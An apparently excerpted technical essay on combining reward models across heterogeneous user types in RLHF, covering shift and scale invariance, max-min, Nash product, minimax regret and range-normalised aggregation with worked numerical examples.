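The overall level of a reward model's scores is a by-product of training. In a typical reward model, the last step adds a constant to every score. This constant cancels in every comparison, so the comparison loss never adjusts it. The rest of the network can also raise or lower all the scores together while it learns the gaps between them.

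Assuming a particular formula for the reward doesn't solve the problem. Mukherjee and colleagues assume in their theory that each reward is a weighted sum of known features, which can determine the reward's level. But the level then depends on how an engineer defined the features. Suppose A's reward falls by 0.01 for each extra word and B doesn't care about length. Measuring length as the word count minus 100, instead of the word count itself, raises all of A's rewards by 1 and leaves B's unchanged.

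Another option is to set the level by convention. In *Projection Optimization*, Xiong and Singh (2025) study a family of rules that includes max-min, and they fix the missing constant by assuming that every reward has the same average under some known base policy. Applied to user types, this assumes that everyone is equally well off, on average, under that policy. In the example, response-level max-min then picks y3 if the base policy is uniform, but y2 if the base policy gives y2 80% of the time and the others 10% each. The convention makes the result definite but provides no evidence about who is worse off.

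Park and colleagues also consider feedback in which people divide 100% among several answers according to how much they like each one. These percentages contain no arbitrary constant, and they prove that combining them is equivalent to combining rewards with the exponential rule. The theorem assumes that everyone's rewards have a common lower bound, but the proof also requires the sum of exp(r) over the listed answers to be the same for every person. This amounts to choosing a common zero that depends on the list.

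The list of answers can therefore change the result. With α = −∞, this method scores each answer by the lowest percentage that any type gives it, and y3 wins in the original example. Suppose a fourth answer is added, with a reward of 0 for A and 12 for B. Most of B's percentage moves to the new answer, which leaves B with low percentages for the other three. The winner changes from y3 to y2, although both types' rewards for those two answers are the same as before.

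Rating scales offer better evidence than comparisons because they can show that a user rates every response low, such as two out of ten. But if A's users are simply harsher markers, max-min will treat them as worse off and give them too much weight. More specific questions, such as whether a response meets a fixed standard of accuracy, would reduce differences in marking, but they wouldn't show whether one user needs an accurate answer more urgently than another.

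Asking about levels also gives people a reason to exaggerate. Park and colleagues describe a group dividing 100% between two answers. One person wants a split of 60% and 40%, and everyone else wants 20% and 80%. Taking the lowest percentage for each answer and rescaling gives 33% and 67%. If the first person instead reports 87% and 13%, the result is 60% and 40%, which is what that person wanted. Max-min creates a similar incentive when it combines ratings, since a user who rates every response lower may gain influence by appearing worse off.

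## The Nash product and minimax regret: measuring from a reference point

Multiplying users' rewards also favours people who have less, but the result doesn't depend only on the worst off. Rewards of 1 and 9 have a product of 9, while rewards of 5 and 5, which have the same total, have a product of 25. But the product, like the minimum, depends on where zero is set. In the running example, three versions of the rewards predict the same choices but produce three different winners.

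| Version | A's rewards | B's rewards | Products for y1, y2, y3 | Top response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6, 1, 4 | 3, 9, 4 | 18, 9, 16 | y1 |
| A raised by 10 | 16, 11, 14 | 3, 9, 4 | 48, 99, 56 | y2 |
| B lowered by 2 | 6, 1, 4 | 1, 7, 2 | 6, 7, 8 | y3 |

The product is more sensitive to shifts than max-min, because adding the same constant to every reward can change which response wins. Adding 10 to both types' rewards gives products of 208, 209 and 196, so y2 wins. Subtracting 10 makes every reward negative and gives 28, 9 and 36, so y3 wins. When both rewards are negative, lowering one type's reward for a response raises its product.

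### Gains over a reference outcome

The usual remedy is to multiply gains instead of rewards. Nakamura and Kaneko (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, assume that one option, which they call the origin, is among the worst for everyone. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) quotes their illustration: "we may imagine all the members of the society die". Their rule measures how much each person's utility exceeds its level at the origin, then multiplies these gains together. It is named after John Nash, who used the same product in his 1950 theory of bargaining.

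The origin is an outcome rather than a number, so adding a constant to a type's rewards also shifts its reward at the origin. Suppose a developer chooses a fixed reply y0, such as a polite refusal, as the origin, and both types originally value it at 0. If we add 10 to A's rewards, A's reward for y0 becomes 10, and A's gain from y1 is 16 − 10 = 6, the same as before. We can measure this gain from comparisons, since a type A user picks y1 over y0 with probability σ(6) ≈ 0.998.

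For training with a KL penalty, it helps to take logarithms. The combined reward is then

R(y) = Σ w_u · log( r(y; u) − r(y0; u) ),

where the sum is over user types and the weights w_u are positive. Shifts cancel inside the brackets. Multiplying all of A's rewards by a positive number k, including the reward for y0, adds w_A · log k to every score, which doesn't affect the policy either. The rule is therefore policy-invariant even if each type's reward has its own arbitrary scale as well as its own arbitrary constant.

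The optimal policy has a simple form:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · Π ( r(y; u) − r(y0; u) )^(w_u/β).

With weights of 1/2, β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the probabilities of y1, y2 and y3 are proportional to the square roots of 18, 9 and 16, which gives 0.377, 0.267 and 0.356.

Without the logarithm, the product of gains is still unaffected by shifts in a type's rewards, and rescaling those rewards never changes the product's ranking. But doubling A's rewards doubles every score, which has the same effect on the policy as halving β.

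### An extra input

This is consistent with the result that only affine rules fix the policy. That result covers only pointwise rules, and the Nash rule isn't pointwise because it also uses the rewards for y0 to score every response.

Let r be the list of everyone's rewards for a response, and s the list of their rewards for y0. A shift c turns f(r, s) into f(r + c, s + c). The shift cancels in r − s, so any function of r − s passes the test.

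Once there is a reference point, invariance to shifts doesn't narrow the choice of rule. Maximizing the average gain over y0 selects y2, maximizing the product of gains selects y1, and maximizing the lowest gain selects y3, yet all three rules are policy-invariant.

The reference point relaxes Arrow's independence condition. Shilov and colleagues use a weaker version from Roberts, in which the ranking of two outcomes may also depend on people's utilities at one reference outcome. Shilov, He and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to road traffic in *Invariant Price of Anarchy*, measuring each driver's saving relative to the cost at which that driver would stop travelling.

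They report that if drivers' savings share a unit, the remaining rules form a family with one parameter for aversion to inequality. The family includes the sum, the Nash product and, at the extreme, the minimum. The conditions they list also allow other rules, such as the average saving plus the lowest saving, so getting the family requires a further assumption, for example that a driver who saves the same amount under two options doesn't influence the choice between them. If each driver's unit is instead arbitrary, only a weighted Nash product remains.

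The last result follows from the proofs in earlier sections, with log gains in place of rewards. Multiplying someone's gains by k adds log k to their log gains, so rescaling each person's gains separately shifts their log gains separately. A continuous rule whose ranking is unchanged by these rescalings must rank by a weighted sum of log gains, and one whose KL-regularised policy is unchanged must be such a sum plus a constant.

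If all types share the same logistic curve, comparisons already fix the unit, so ignoring scale is useful only when that assumption fails. Ignoring scale also has a drawback. If we divided all of A's rewards by 100, a type A user would pick y1 over y0 only about 51.5% of the time, but the Nash rule would give this nearly indifferent user as much influence as before.

### Responses that leave someone below the reference point

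The logarithm of a negative number is undefined, and the product of two losses is positive. Nakamura and Kaneko avoid both problems by assuming that the origin is bad for everyone. A developer who picks a more ordinary reference point can't assume this.

Under a uniform reference policy, the expected reward is 3.67 for type A and 5.33 for type B. Relative to these reference points, the gains from the three responses are 2.33, −2.67 and 0.33 for A, and −2.33, 3.67 and −1.33 for B. Every response leaves one type below its reference point, so the Nash product can't score any of them.

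If the model randomises between y1 and y2, giving y1 between 53% and 61% of the time, both types do better than under the reference policy. The product of their expected gains is highest when the model gives y1 about 57% of the time. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends Nakamura and Kaneko's theorem to this setting, with axioms under which the only way to rank policies is by the product of agents' expected rewards.

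Allowing policies that mix responses doesn't guarantee that every user can gain. If B's reward is always 10 minus A's, any policy that improves on the reference policy for A is worse for B, so no policy gives both a positive gain. Even among a million users, one who prefers y0 to every other response makes the rule undefined for every policy. Dropping that user from the product would make the rule defined again, but it would ignore the user the model serves worst.

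Small gains also cause problems. A reward estimate can easily be off by 0.09. If such an error lowers someone's estimated gain from 0.1 to 0.01, the logarithm of the gain falls by 2.3, as much as if the gain had dropped from 10 to 1. Training also normally starts from the reference policy, so if that policy is the reference point, every gain is zero at the start and the objective is minus infinity.

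### Using the worst response as zero

*Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback* (Zhong, Deng and colleagues, 2024) sets each person's zero at the lowest reward they give any response to the prompt, so nobody's reward can fall below it. The paper also mentions using the reward under a reference policy instead.

Their method first estimates everyone's rewards together, assuming that people share a small number of features. It then finds the range of reward functions that fit each person's choices reasonably well. For each policy, it computes the lowest average product of gains that reward functions in those ranges would give. Finally, it picks the policy with the highest such cautious estimate.

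There is a proven upper limit on how far the resulting policy falls short of the best one. The limit shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons per person, and it grows with the number of people. It also depends on how well the data cover each person's worst response, because an error in estimating that response's reward shifts the zero point from which all of that person's other responses are measured.

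That requirement is hard to meet for a language model. The worst possible response to a prompt is probably an insult or gibberish, and annotators rarely see either, so the learned reward is unreliable for such responses. Zhong and colleagues call the lowest reward easy to compute, which is reasonable when the options are a short list but less so when they include every possible string of words.

In the running example, A's worst response is y2, with a reward of 1, and B's is y1, with a reward of 3. The products of the users' gains over these rewards are 0 for y1, 0 for y2 and 3 for y3, so y3 wins. That result depends on restricting the model to one response. A coin flip between y1 and y2 gives A an expected gain of 2.5 and B an expected gain of 3, for a product of 7.5, compared with 3 for y3.

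Maximizing the product of expected gains also sets weights implicitly. A small increase in someone's expected gain raises its logarithm in inverse proportion to that gain. The optimal policy therefore also maximizes a weighted average of rewards in which type u's weight is w_u divided by its expected gain at the optimum. For the coin flip, the relative weights are 1/2.5 and 1/3, which gives A 6/11 of the total, the share at which y1 and y2 tie. Max-min also sets weights implicitly, but the Nash product derives them from gains that comparisons can measure.

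### A softer penalty for falling short

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, use a function that stays defined when a response is worse than the reference. They replace each reward with

log σ( r(x, y) − r_ref(x) ),

where r_ref(x) is the reward of a reference response to the same prompt. Under Bradley-Terry, σ of this difference is the probability that an annotator prefers y to the reference response. Wang and colleagues note that any non-linear function of the raw reward would depend on the arbitrary constant. Subtracting the reference reward removes it.

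They designed the method to combine properties, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, rather than users. Adding log probabilities multiplies the probabilities, so if the judgements are independent, the sum is the log probability that a response beats its reference on every property. In one of their examples, a response beats the reference 90% of the time on each of two properties, while another does so 45% of the time on the first and 99% on the second. The raw rewards add up to the same total for both responses. After the transformation, the balanced response becomes about 1.8 times as likely as the other, if the starting model gave them equal probability and the KL penalty has a weight of 1.

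The sum over user types is the log probability that a randomly chosen A user and a randomly chosen B user both prefer the response to the reference. With y0 as the reference, this probability is 0.950 for y1, 0.731 for y2 and 0.964 for y3, so y3 has the highest sum.

The rule behaves differently depending on how high the reference is. When rewards are far below the reference, log σ(t) is close to t, so the scores are close to a plain sum. For example, if both types valued the reference response at 10, y2 would win, as it does under the average. When rewards are far above the reference, log σ(t) is close to −exp(−t), and the ranking approaches that of Park and colleagues' exponential rule with α = −1. A developer who raises or lowers the reference therefore also changes how much priority the rule gives to people who have less.

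For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations on "I can't answer that" as the reference. A refusal isn't a useful standard for helpfulness, so for that they sampled 64 responses per prompt from the model before alignment and used the 85th percentile of their rewards. Adding a constant to either reward moves its reference by the same amount.

In experiments with a small version of Google's PaLM 2 model, the transformed rewards did better than a sum of raw rewards at every strength of the KL penalty tested. One test counted a response as helpful if it beat the 85th percentile of the original model's responses, which is close to the training objective. The other used a larger language model as the judge.

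### Minimax regret

We can also measure how far each user falls below a high reference point, rather than how much they gain above a low one. A type's regret is the reward it loses when the model follows a shared policy instead of the best policy for that type. The minimax regret policy makes the largest regret of any type as small as possible.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, define the regret of type u as

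Regret_u(π) = E[ r(x, y; u) under π*_u ] − E[ r(x, y; u) under π ],

where π*_u is the KL-regularised optimal policy for that type alone. They then look for

min over π of max over u of ( max(0, Regret_u(π)) + β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ) ).

The inner maximum with zero is there because a shared policy can give a type more reward than π*_u does, though it then incurs a larger KL penalty.

Adding a constant c to a type's reward changes both expectations by c, so regret stays the same. The method can also work without reward models, because each type's best policy determines that type's reward up to a constant for each prompt, and that constant cancels too.

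Minimax regret is equivalent to max-min after shifting each type's rewards so that its own best policy has an expected reward of zero. The type with the lowest expected reward is then the one with the largest regret. This shift fixes the additive constants that max-min leaves arbitrary.

In the running example, with β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, type A's best policy gives it an expected reward of about 5.73, and type B's gives it about 8.95. Measuring each type's reward from these values is equivalent to adding 3.22 to A's rewards before applying max-min. The resulting policy gives y1, y2 and y3 probabilities of about 0.30, 0.52 and 0.18, and each type has a regret of about 2.7. The implicit weights are 0.497 for A and 0.503 for B, so this policy is almost the same as the plain average's. With other rewards, the two policies could differ much more.

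Comparing regrets still requires a common unit. Doubling all of B's rewards doubles B's regret under any fixed pair of policies and gives B more influence. Dividing each type's regret by the range of its rewards would remove the unit but make the range an extra input.

The term also has a different meaning in research on training. In *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training*, Zang, Dong and colleagues (2026) take the loss on the worst data source at each training step and subtract the lowest worst-source loss that any model could achieve. They then add up these differences over the training run. They subtract the same number for every source, so if the losses came from separately learned rewards, the unknown constants could still decide which source looks worst.

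### Training for the smallest regret

Chidambaram and colleagues don't assume that the developer knows each annotator's type. Like MaxMin-RLHF, their method uses expectation-maximisation to find the types, but it trains one policy per type instead of one reward model. It does this with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model, and it weights each annotator's choices by the probability that the annotator belongs to the type. (The paper also proves that choices among three responses can reveal the mix of types when isolated pairwise choices can't.)

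A second algorithm combines the separate policies into one shared policy. In its full form, it repeatedly generates responses from the shared policy, uses the separate policies to estimate each type's regret, and gives more weight to types with more regret. It then trains the shared policy for one step to reduce the weighted total of regret and KL penalty. This takes a lot of compute because all the separate policies must score the new responses.

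For their experiments, Chidambaram and colleagues use an approximation that takes less compute. It runs DPO for a few batches on everyone's comparisons, with more weight on annotators who probably belong to high-regret types, and then updates those weights. Its objective isn't quite minimax regret. Aouad and colleagues found that fitting one reward to a mixed population gives extra influence to people whose choices are close to 50/50, so the approximation may miss the minimax-regret policy even with the right weights on annotators.

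They tested it on Mistral 7B, an open language model, with two sets of simulated annotators. The first set answers opinion-poll questions with the same frequencies as people in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. The second has three invented personalities that choose between phrases describing how a person behaves. The table shows the largest regret of any group, so lower is better.

| Method | Opinion polls | Personality phrases |
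|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret, cheaper version | 1.73 | 3.44 |
| DPO on everyone's comparisons | 3.18 | 4.14 |
| Equal mixture of the separate policies | 3.54 | 6.26 |

On the opinion polls, the method cuts the largest regret by 46% compared with ordinary DPO, and only the Mexican group has any regret left. On the personality phrases, the reduction is 17%, and another group's regret rises from 1.46 to 1.74. The paper describes regret on this data as almost halved, which is true only relative to the equal mixture. It gives one value per method without error bars and doesn't test a max-min policy, so the results don't show how much it matters to use regret instead of reward.

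### When an unchosen response changes the result

Each type's regret depends on the best policy available to it, so adding a response can change the result even if the model never uses that response. In the simplest case, there is no KL penalty and the model chooses a single response. We start with only y1 and y2, then add y5, which has a reward of 9 for A and 0 for B.

| Available responses | Largest regret from y1 | Largest regret from y2 | Largest regret from y5 | Choice |
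|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1, y2 | 6 | 5 | – | y2 |
| y1, y2, y5 | 6 | 8 | 9 | y1 |

A's regret from y2 is 5 before y5 is available and 8 afterwards, because A could then have had 9. B's regrets from y1 and y2 stay the same, and no user's rewards for them have changed, but minimax regret now picks y1.

One could defend this result by saying that y5 shows how much A is giving up, but someone has to decide which responses count as available. If the developer would never allow y5, perhaps because it is unsafe, it seems odd to compensate A for not getting it.

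The KL penalty can reduce this effect. Suppose the reference policy gives y5 a probability of one in a million and splits the rest equally between y1 and y2. With β = 1, A's best policy would give y5 about 0.004% of the time, so adding it would hardly change A's regret. With β = 0.1, the setting Chidambaram and colleagues use for DPO, A's best policy would give y5 almost every time, so y5 can decide the result even though the reference policy almost never produces it.

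Zhong and colleagues' zero has the same weakness at the other end of the scale. With this zero, y3 wins among y1, y2 and y3. If we add a nonsense reply that both types value at 0, the gains equal the original rewards, and y1 wins. A fixed reference reply avoids this because the other responses' gains don't depend on which responses are available.

### Who chooses the reference point?

The table compares four reference points in the running example. For the last two rules, the lowest gain can be negative. When gains are measured from the best response, maximising the lowest gain is the same as minimising the largest regret. The average selects y2 in every row.

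| Reference point | A's and B's rewards there | Product of gains | Lowest gain | Log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply y0 | 0, 0 | y1 | y3 | y3 |
| Each type's worst response | 1, 3 | y3 | y3 | y3 |
| Uniform reference policy | 3.67, 5.33 | undefined | y3 | y3 |
| Each type's best response | 6, 9 | undefined | y2 and y3 tie | y2 |

Adding a constant to a user's rewards doesn't change the result of any of these rules, so invariance gives no reason to prefer one reference point over another. Each reference point treats some situation as an equal starting point for everyone, and whoever chooses it has to explain why.

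The reference policy is convenient because training already uses one. But it reflects the text and examples the developer trained it on, and it may already serve some people better than others. If it gave y2 80% of the time and y1 and y3 10% each, the Nash product of expected gains would select a mixture with only 17% on y1, down from 57% with the uniform policy. B's existing advantage would become B's minimum. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course materials, makes a similar point about DPO, where the choice of reference policy affects whose preferences count more. A developer who uses this reference point would have to defend the earlier training as a fair starting point.

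In bargaining theory, the usual reference point is what people would have without an agreement. For a language model's users, this might be another model or a search engine, and users who leave the service provide some evidence of how good their alternatives are. The Nash product gives more weight to people with smaller gains, so users with good alternatives have more influence than those with none, who gain more from any response. This weighting makes sense as a prediction of what bargainers would accept but is harder to defend as a standard of fairness.

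Minimax regret has a related problem when the model handles someone's language badly. Every response may be poor for that person, including the best one available, so they lose little by sharing a policy. Their regret is therefore small, and minimax regret gives them little priority. Max-min would put them first if we had reliable reward levels. Choosing minimax regret means accepting responsibility for what people lose by sharing a policy, but not for how badly off they were to begin with.

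A fixed reply is the easiest reference point to publish and debate, but its value depends on the prompt. A refusal is nearly worthless to someone who asks for a recipe, but it may be the best available reply to a dangerous request, and then most other responses fall below the reference point. The developer would probably need different reference replies for different kinds of prompt, and would have to justify each one.

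Measuring gains from a fixed reply also gives users a reason to misstate their preferences. With y0 at its true value of 0 for both types, the Nash product selects y1, which B values at 3. Suppose type B users instead answer as if their reward for y0 were 2.9, which means choosing it over y1 about 47.5% of the time. B's apparent gains become 0.1, 6.1 and 1.1, and the products become 0.6, 6.1 and 4.4, so the rule selects y2, B's favourite.

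## When each user's scale is unknown too

The case for weighted averages assumes that every type turns rewards into choices through the same function σ. But some annotators read both answers carefully and others skim, so a type that skims can look nearly indifferent between responses it values very differently.

To allow for this, let s_u be a positive number that measures how consistently type u chooses:

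Pr(y2 preferred to y1; u) = σ( s_u · ( r(y2; u) − r(y1; u) ) ).

The comparisons now determine only the product of s_u and the reward gap. If A's rewards are 12, 2 and 8 but s_A is 1/2, A's choice probabilities are the same as in the original example. A's rewards are therefore known only up to a positive factor and a shift. Marichal (2009), in *Aggregation functions for decision making*, calls this an interval scale and gives temperature as an example. Averaging two types' rewards is then like averaging a Celsius temperature with a Fahrenheit one.

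With A's rewards doubled and B's unchanged, the averages for y1, y2 and y3 are 7.5, 5.5 and 6, so the top response switches from y2 to y1. Multiplying A's rewards by any factor above 1.2 causes the same switch.

### One unknown factor for everyone

Suppose first that all types choose equally consistently, but we don't know how consistently. Each type's rewards are then known only up to a shift of their own and a scale factor b that all types share. Economists have studied this case as cardinal unit comparability, under which a weighted sum ranks responses the same way whatever the shifts and b are.

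The policy changes, because multiplying every combined score by b has the same effect as dividing β by b. Using another continuous pointwise rule doesn't prevent this, because a policy-invariant rule has to be affine. The factor b multiplies every gap between an affine rule's scores, so a gap stays fixed only if it is zero.

This is a small problem in practice, because a developer can limit the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy and pick the policy with the highest expected combined reward within that limit. The factor b doesn't affect which policy that is.

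### Separate factors leave one type in charge

If each type has its own unknown factor, much less survives. A continuous rule whose ranking is unaffected by shifts is either constant or an increasing function of a weighted sum. Suppose two types, A and B, both have nonzero weights w_A and w_B. Because rewards are free to vary, there are two responses whose gaps d_A and d_B satisfy

w_A · d_A = 2 and w_B · d_B = −1,

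with no gap for any other type. The weighted gap is 2 − 1 = 1, so the second response ranks higher. Tripling B's rewards makes the weighted gap 2 − 3 = −1, and the ranking reverses. At most one type can therefore have a nonzero weight, so the rule either follows a single type or ranks all responses equally. (A negative weight would mean ranking responses by how much that type dislikes them, which unanimity excludes.)

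Policy-invariance is even stricter. Even a rule that uses only A's rewards fails, because doubling them raises the probability of y1 from 0.876 to 0.982 at β = 1. Only constant rules pass, and they always return the reference policy. If the developer fixes the KL divergence instead of β, the rule that uses only A's rewards passes too, but the developer still can't take both types into account.

Equal treatment excludes rules that follow one type, so a developer who insists on it is left with a constant rule.

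### Noiseless choices and Arrow's theorem

If annotators always pick the response with the higher reward, the comparisons show only how each type ranks the responses, so any increasing transformation of a type's rewards fits the comparisons equally well. In the example, A ranks the responses y1, y3, y2, and B ranks them in the opposite order. A developer couldn't tell from these rankings whether each type finds y3 nearly as good as its favourite or nearly as bad as its worst response.

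Multiplying by a positive factor and adding a constant are both increasing transformations, so a continuous pointwise rule again has to either follow one type or ignore everyone. Marichal and Mesiar (2009) credit this result to Kim in *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale*. They report that the result holds without continuity if the values can be any number in an open interval.

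Arrow's theorem also covers rules that don't give each response a numerical score. As Hall and colleagues state it, with at least three options, no such rule can satisfy unanimity, non-dictatorship and independence (ranking two options only by how people rank those two).

Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility remains even when each person's utilities are known up to a shift and a positive factor. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) explains that this is because, under independence, only the order of a person's utilities for the two options being compared can matter. For example, a shift and a positive factor can turn A's rewards of 6 and 1 for y1 and y2 into 100 and 99, or any other pair in which the first is larger.

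With a third response, the relative sizes of a user's reward gaps become informative. For user A, the gap between y1 and y2 is 2.5 times the gap between y1 and y3, and that ratio stays the same if A's rewards are all shifted by a constant or multiplied by a positive factor. A rule can use this information only if its ranking of two responses may depend on the rewards of other responses. The Nash product, which multiplies users' gains over a fixed reply, depends on just one other response, the fixed reply. Its logarithm gives a policy that does not change when each user's rewards are rescaled separately.

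### Giving everyone the same range

Another approach is to rescale each type's rewards so that its worst response scores 0 and its best scores 1, and then add them up:

R(y) = Σ ( r(y; u) − min_u ) / ( max_u − min_u ),

where the sum is over user types, and min_u and max_u are type u's lowest and highest rewards. Shifts cancel in the numerator and denominator, and factors cancel in the ratio, so the policy is the same for every consistent reward. This rule is called relative utilitarianism, and Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens derived it from a set of axioms in 1999.

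In the running example, A's rescaled rewards for y1, y2 and y3 are 1, 0 and 0.6, and B's are 0, 1 and 0.17. Responses y1 and y2 tie with a total of 1, ahead of y3's 0.77. When there are two types and each one's favourite response is the other's worst, the two favourites always tie.

Researchers who study voting and the division of goods often rescale utilities differently, so that each person's utilities add up to one. Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, collects common reasons for normalising and observes that most ways of combining utilities make sense only on a common scale. Many common scales are possible. The rescaling in each row below removes both the shift and the factor.

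| Rescaling of each type's rewards | Combined scores of y1, y2, y3 | Top response |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 0, best 1 | 1, 1, 0.77 | y1 and y2 tie |
| Worst 0, total 1 | 0.63, 0.86, 0.52 | y2 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 0.25, 0.10, −0.35 | y1 |

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) face the same choice in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*. They ask people to compare the overall results of different ways of allocating donor hearts, and assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of goals such as fewer deaths on the waiting list. The answers can show how a person trades one goal against another, but even noiseless answers can't show the overall size of the weights. Some of their algorithms set this size by making the weights sum to one, and others by making the squares of the weights sum to one.

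The two normalisations that the paper calls equivalent are equivalent for a single person's preferences, but not for a sum across people. Someone who cares about only one of two goals has weights of 1 and 0 under both methods, but someone who cares about both equally has weights of 0.5 each under the first and about 0.71 each under the second. Switching to the second method would increase the influence of the person who cares about both goals by 41%.

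Rescaling separately for each prompt causes another problem, because it gives a type the same influence on questions it barely cares about as on those it cares about a great deal. If a type's consistency is the same for every prompt, a developer can instead divide all its rewards by its average range across prompts. This removes the unknown factor but keeps the differences between prompts.

### An inferior response can decide the winner

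Each type's range depends on which responses count. The next table adds a response that both types like less than y3.

| Available responses | A's scores for y1, y2, y3 | B's scores for y1, y2, y3 | Totals | Top response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1, y2, y3 | 1, 0, 0.6 | 0, 1, 0.17 | 1, 1, 0.77 | y1 and y2 tie |
| Also one worth 1 to A and 0 to B | 1, 0, 0.6 | 0.33, 1, 0.44 | 1.33, 1, 1.04 | y1 |
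| Also one worth 0 to A and 3 to B | 1, 0.17, 0.67 | 0, 1, 0.17 | 1, 1.17, 0.83 | y2 |

In the second row, B's strong dislike of the new response widens B's range, which makes B's preference for y2 over y1 look smaller. B loses influence because of a response that nobody would choose. *Quantifying Inefficiency* recounts that Arrow objected to this feature in 1951 and called the rule "extremely unsatisfactory".

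*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) defends letting the ranking of two options depend to some extent on other options, using an example from the economist David Pearce. Four of five children slightly prefer option x, which gives them 1,001 toys each, to option y, which gives them 1,000. The fifth child has a fatal illness that only y would cure. If we rescale each child's utilities to run from 0 to 1 using only x and y, x wins by 4 to 1. If we also include imaginable options in which each of the other children dies, the extra toy becomes a tiny part of their range, and y wins.

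Arrow combined two conditions that can be separated. The first is that the ranking can't depend on people's preferences about unavailable options, and the second is that removing an available option can't change the ranking of the rest. No rule satisfies both along with expected-utility rationality, a strict Pareto condition and equal treatment.

Peitler and Schlag then weaken one condition at a time, using the idea of a comparable option. An option is comparable to a set of others if every person is indifferent between it and some lottery over that set, which means that it lies within everyone's existing range. If only comparable options can be removed without affecting the ranking, the result is relative utilitarianism with ranges measured over the available options. If instead the ranking must ignore only preferences about comparable unavailable options, the ranges cover every possible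 option, as in Dhillon and Mertens's rule. (Both theorems assume that the number of possible options is at least four more than twice the number of people.)

The second version gives the better answer for the sick child. For a language model, however, it has the same weakness as Zhong and colleagues' zero, because it requires each user's worst possible response as well as the best.

*Quantifying Inefficiency* avoids Arrow's objection by measuring each person's range only over the Pareto frontier, the set of policies that can't be improved for one person without making another worse off. In the example, the frontier consists of y1, y2 and their mixtures. The two inferior responses in the table aren't on it, so adding them doesn't change anyone's range, and y1 and y2 still tie.

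With two equally weighted types, this rule always ties their favourite policies on the frontier, because the best point for one type is the worst for the other. A third response can beat both favourites only if both types prefer it to some mixture of them. A good compromise can therefore win, but how strongly each type prefers its favourite cannot break the tie between the two.

Each of these rescalings amounts to choosing a unit. Caradonna and Raines show that relative utilitarianism, Harsanyi's sum and the Nash product all add up utilities in a common unit, and differ only in which unit they use. Relative utilitarianism's unit is the move from a person's worst outcome to their best, so that move counts the same for someone with strong feelings as for someone who is almost indifferent.

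### Comparing a policy with all other policies

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) measures a user's satisfaction by rank instead of reward. A policy's score for a user is the share of all possible policies that give that user a lower expected reward. Adding a constant to the user's rewards or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change this share.

For one prompt and three responses, each policy is a point in a triangle whose corners are the responses, and the share is a fraction of the triangle's area. A prefers y3 to 60% of all policies, while B prefers it to 17%. These shares match the range-normalised scores. With exactly three responses, the two methods always agree on single responses, but they differ for policies that randomise.

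Adding up the shares gives a version of Borda count, a voting rule based on ranks. Maximizing the smallest share instead gives what the paper calls quantile fairness. In the example, the quantile-fair policy chooses y1 59% of the time and y2 41% of the time, and each type prefers it to about 58% of all policies.

For any number of users, some policy gives each of them a share of at least 1/e, or about 37%. The proof uses the centre of mass of the set of policies, which for a single prompt is the policy that gives every response equal probability. Branko Grünbaum proved that any flat cut through the centre of mass of a convex shape leaves at least 1/e of its volume on each side. The policies that a user likes no more than the central one are those on one side of such a cut, so they make up at least 1/e of the set's volume.

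For tasks with several steps, Alamdari and colleagues represent a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, and measure volumes in the space of these frequencies. They tested the method on a simulated inspector who can monitor one of five warehouses at a time. In one version, each of five users cares about a different warehouse, and each user's penalties are multiplied by a random factor. The table shows the Gini index of users' range-normalised rewards, where zero means perfect equality.

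| Rule | Gini index |
|---|---|
| Highest total reward | 0.44 |
| Highest minimum reward | 0.29 |
| Highest total share | 0.02 |
| Highest minimum share | 0.02 |

The share-based rules also gave more equal results with ten users who each cared about a random set of warehouses. But the test assumes that differences in scale are meaningless, since it introduces them at random and then removes them before measuring equality. If one user's penalties were ten times larger because that user had ten times as much to lose, maximising the total reward might be better.

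Shares also depend on what counts as a possible policy. Adding either inferior response from the earlier table leaves y1's probability at 59% or lowers it only to 55%, but it raises both types' shares from 58% to more than 80%, because many of the new policies often give a bad response. Almost every string of words that a language model could produce is gibberish, so any sensible policy would beat nearly all the others for every user, and the differences between shares would be too small to estimate reliably. Limiting the comparison to plausible responses would help, but someone would have to choose them. According to the paper, its algorithms also need further advances to handle more than thousands of users, situations and actions.

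### Modelling how consistently people choose

A developer could instead try to learn each annotator's consistency from the data. In December 2025, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, proposed a model in which everyone shares one reward function r, but consistency depends on information z about the annotator, such as age or expertise:

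Pr(y2 preferred to y1; z) = σ( s(z) · ( r(y2) − r(y1) ) ).

They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and response. They also assume that

s(z) = ψ_0(z) + γ · ψ(z),

where ψ_0 and ψ are known functions and the model learns the weights γ. The offset ψ_0 can't be zero for everyone, because then doubling s and halving r would fit the data equally well. For example, if ψ_0 is 1 and ψ is years of experience, the model assumes that a complete beginner has a consistency of exactly 1. This fixes the unit for everyone else.

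A nonzero offset doesn't remove the ambiguity if ψ also includes a constant term, because the model can then change a beginner's consistency. The paper's proof that its learning algorithm converges also assumes that the comparisons and annotators vary enough, that the estimates of reward and consistency interact only weakly, and that the algorithm starts close to the true values.

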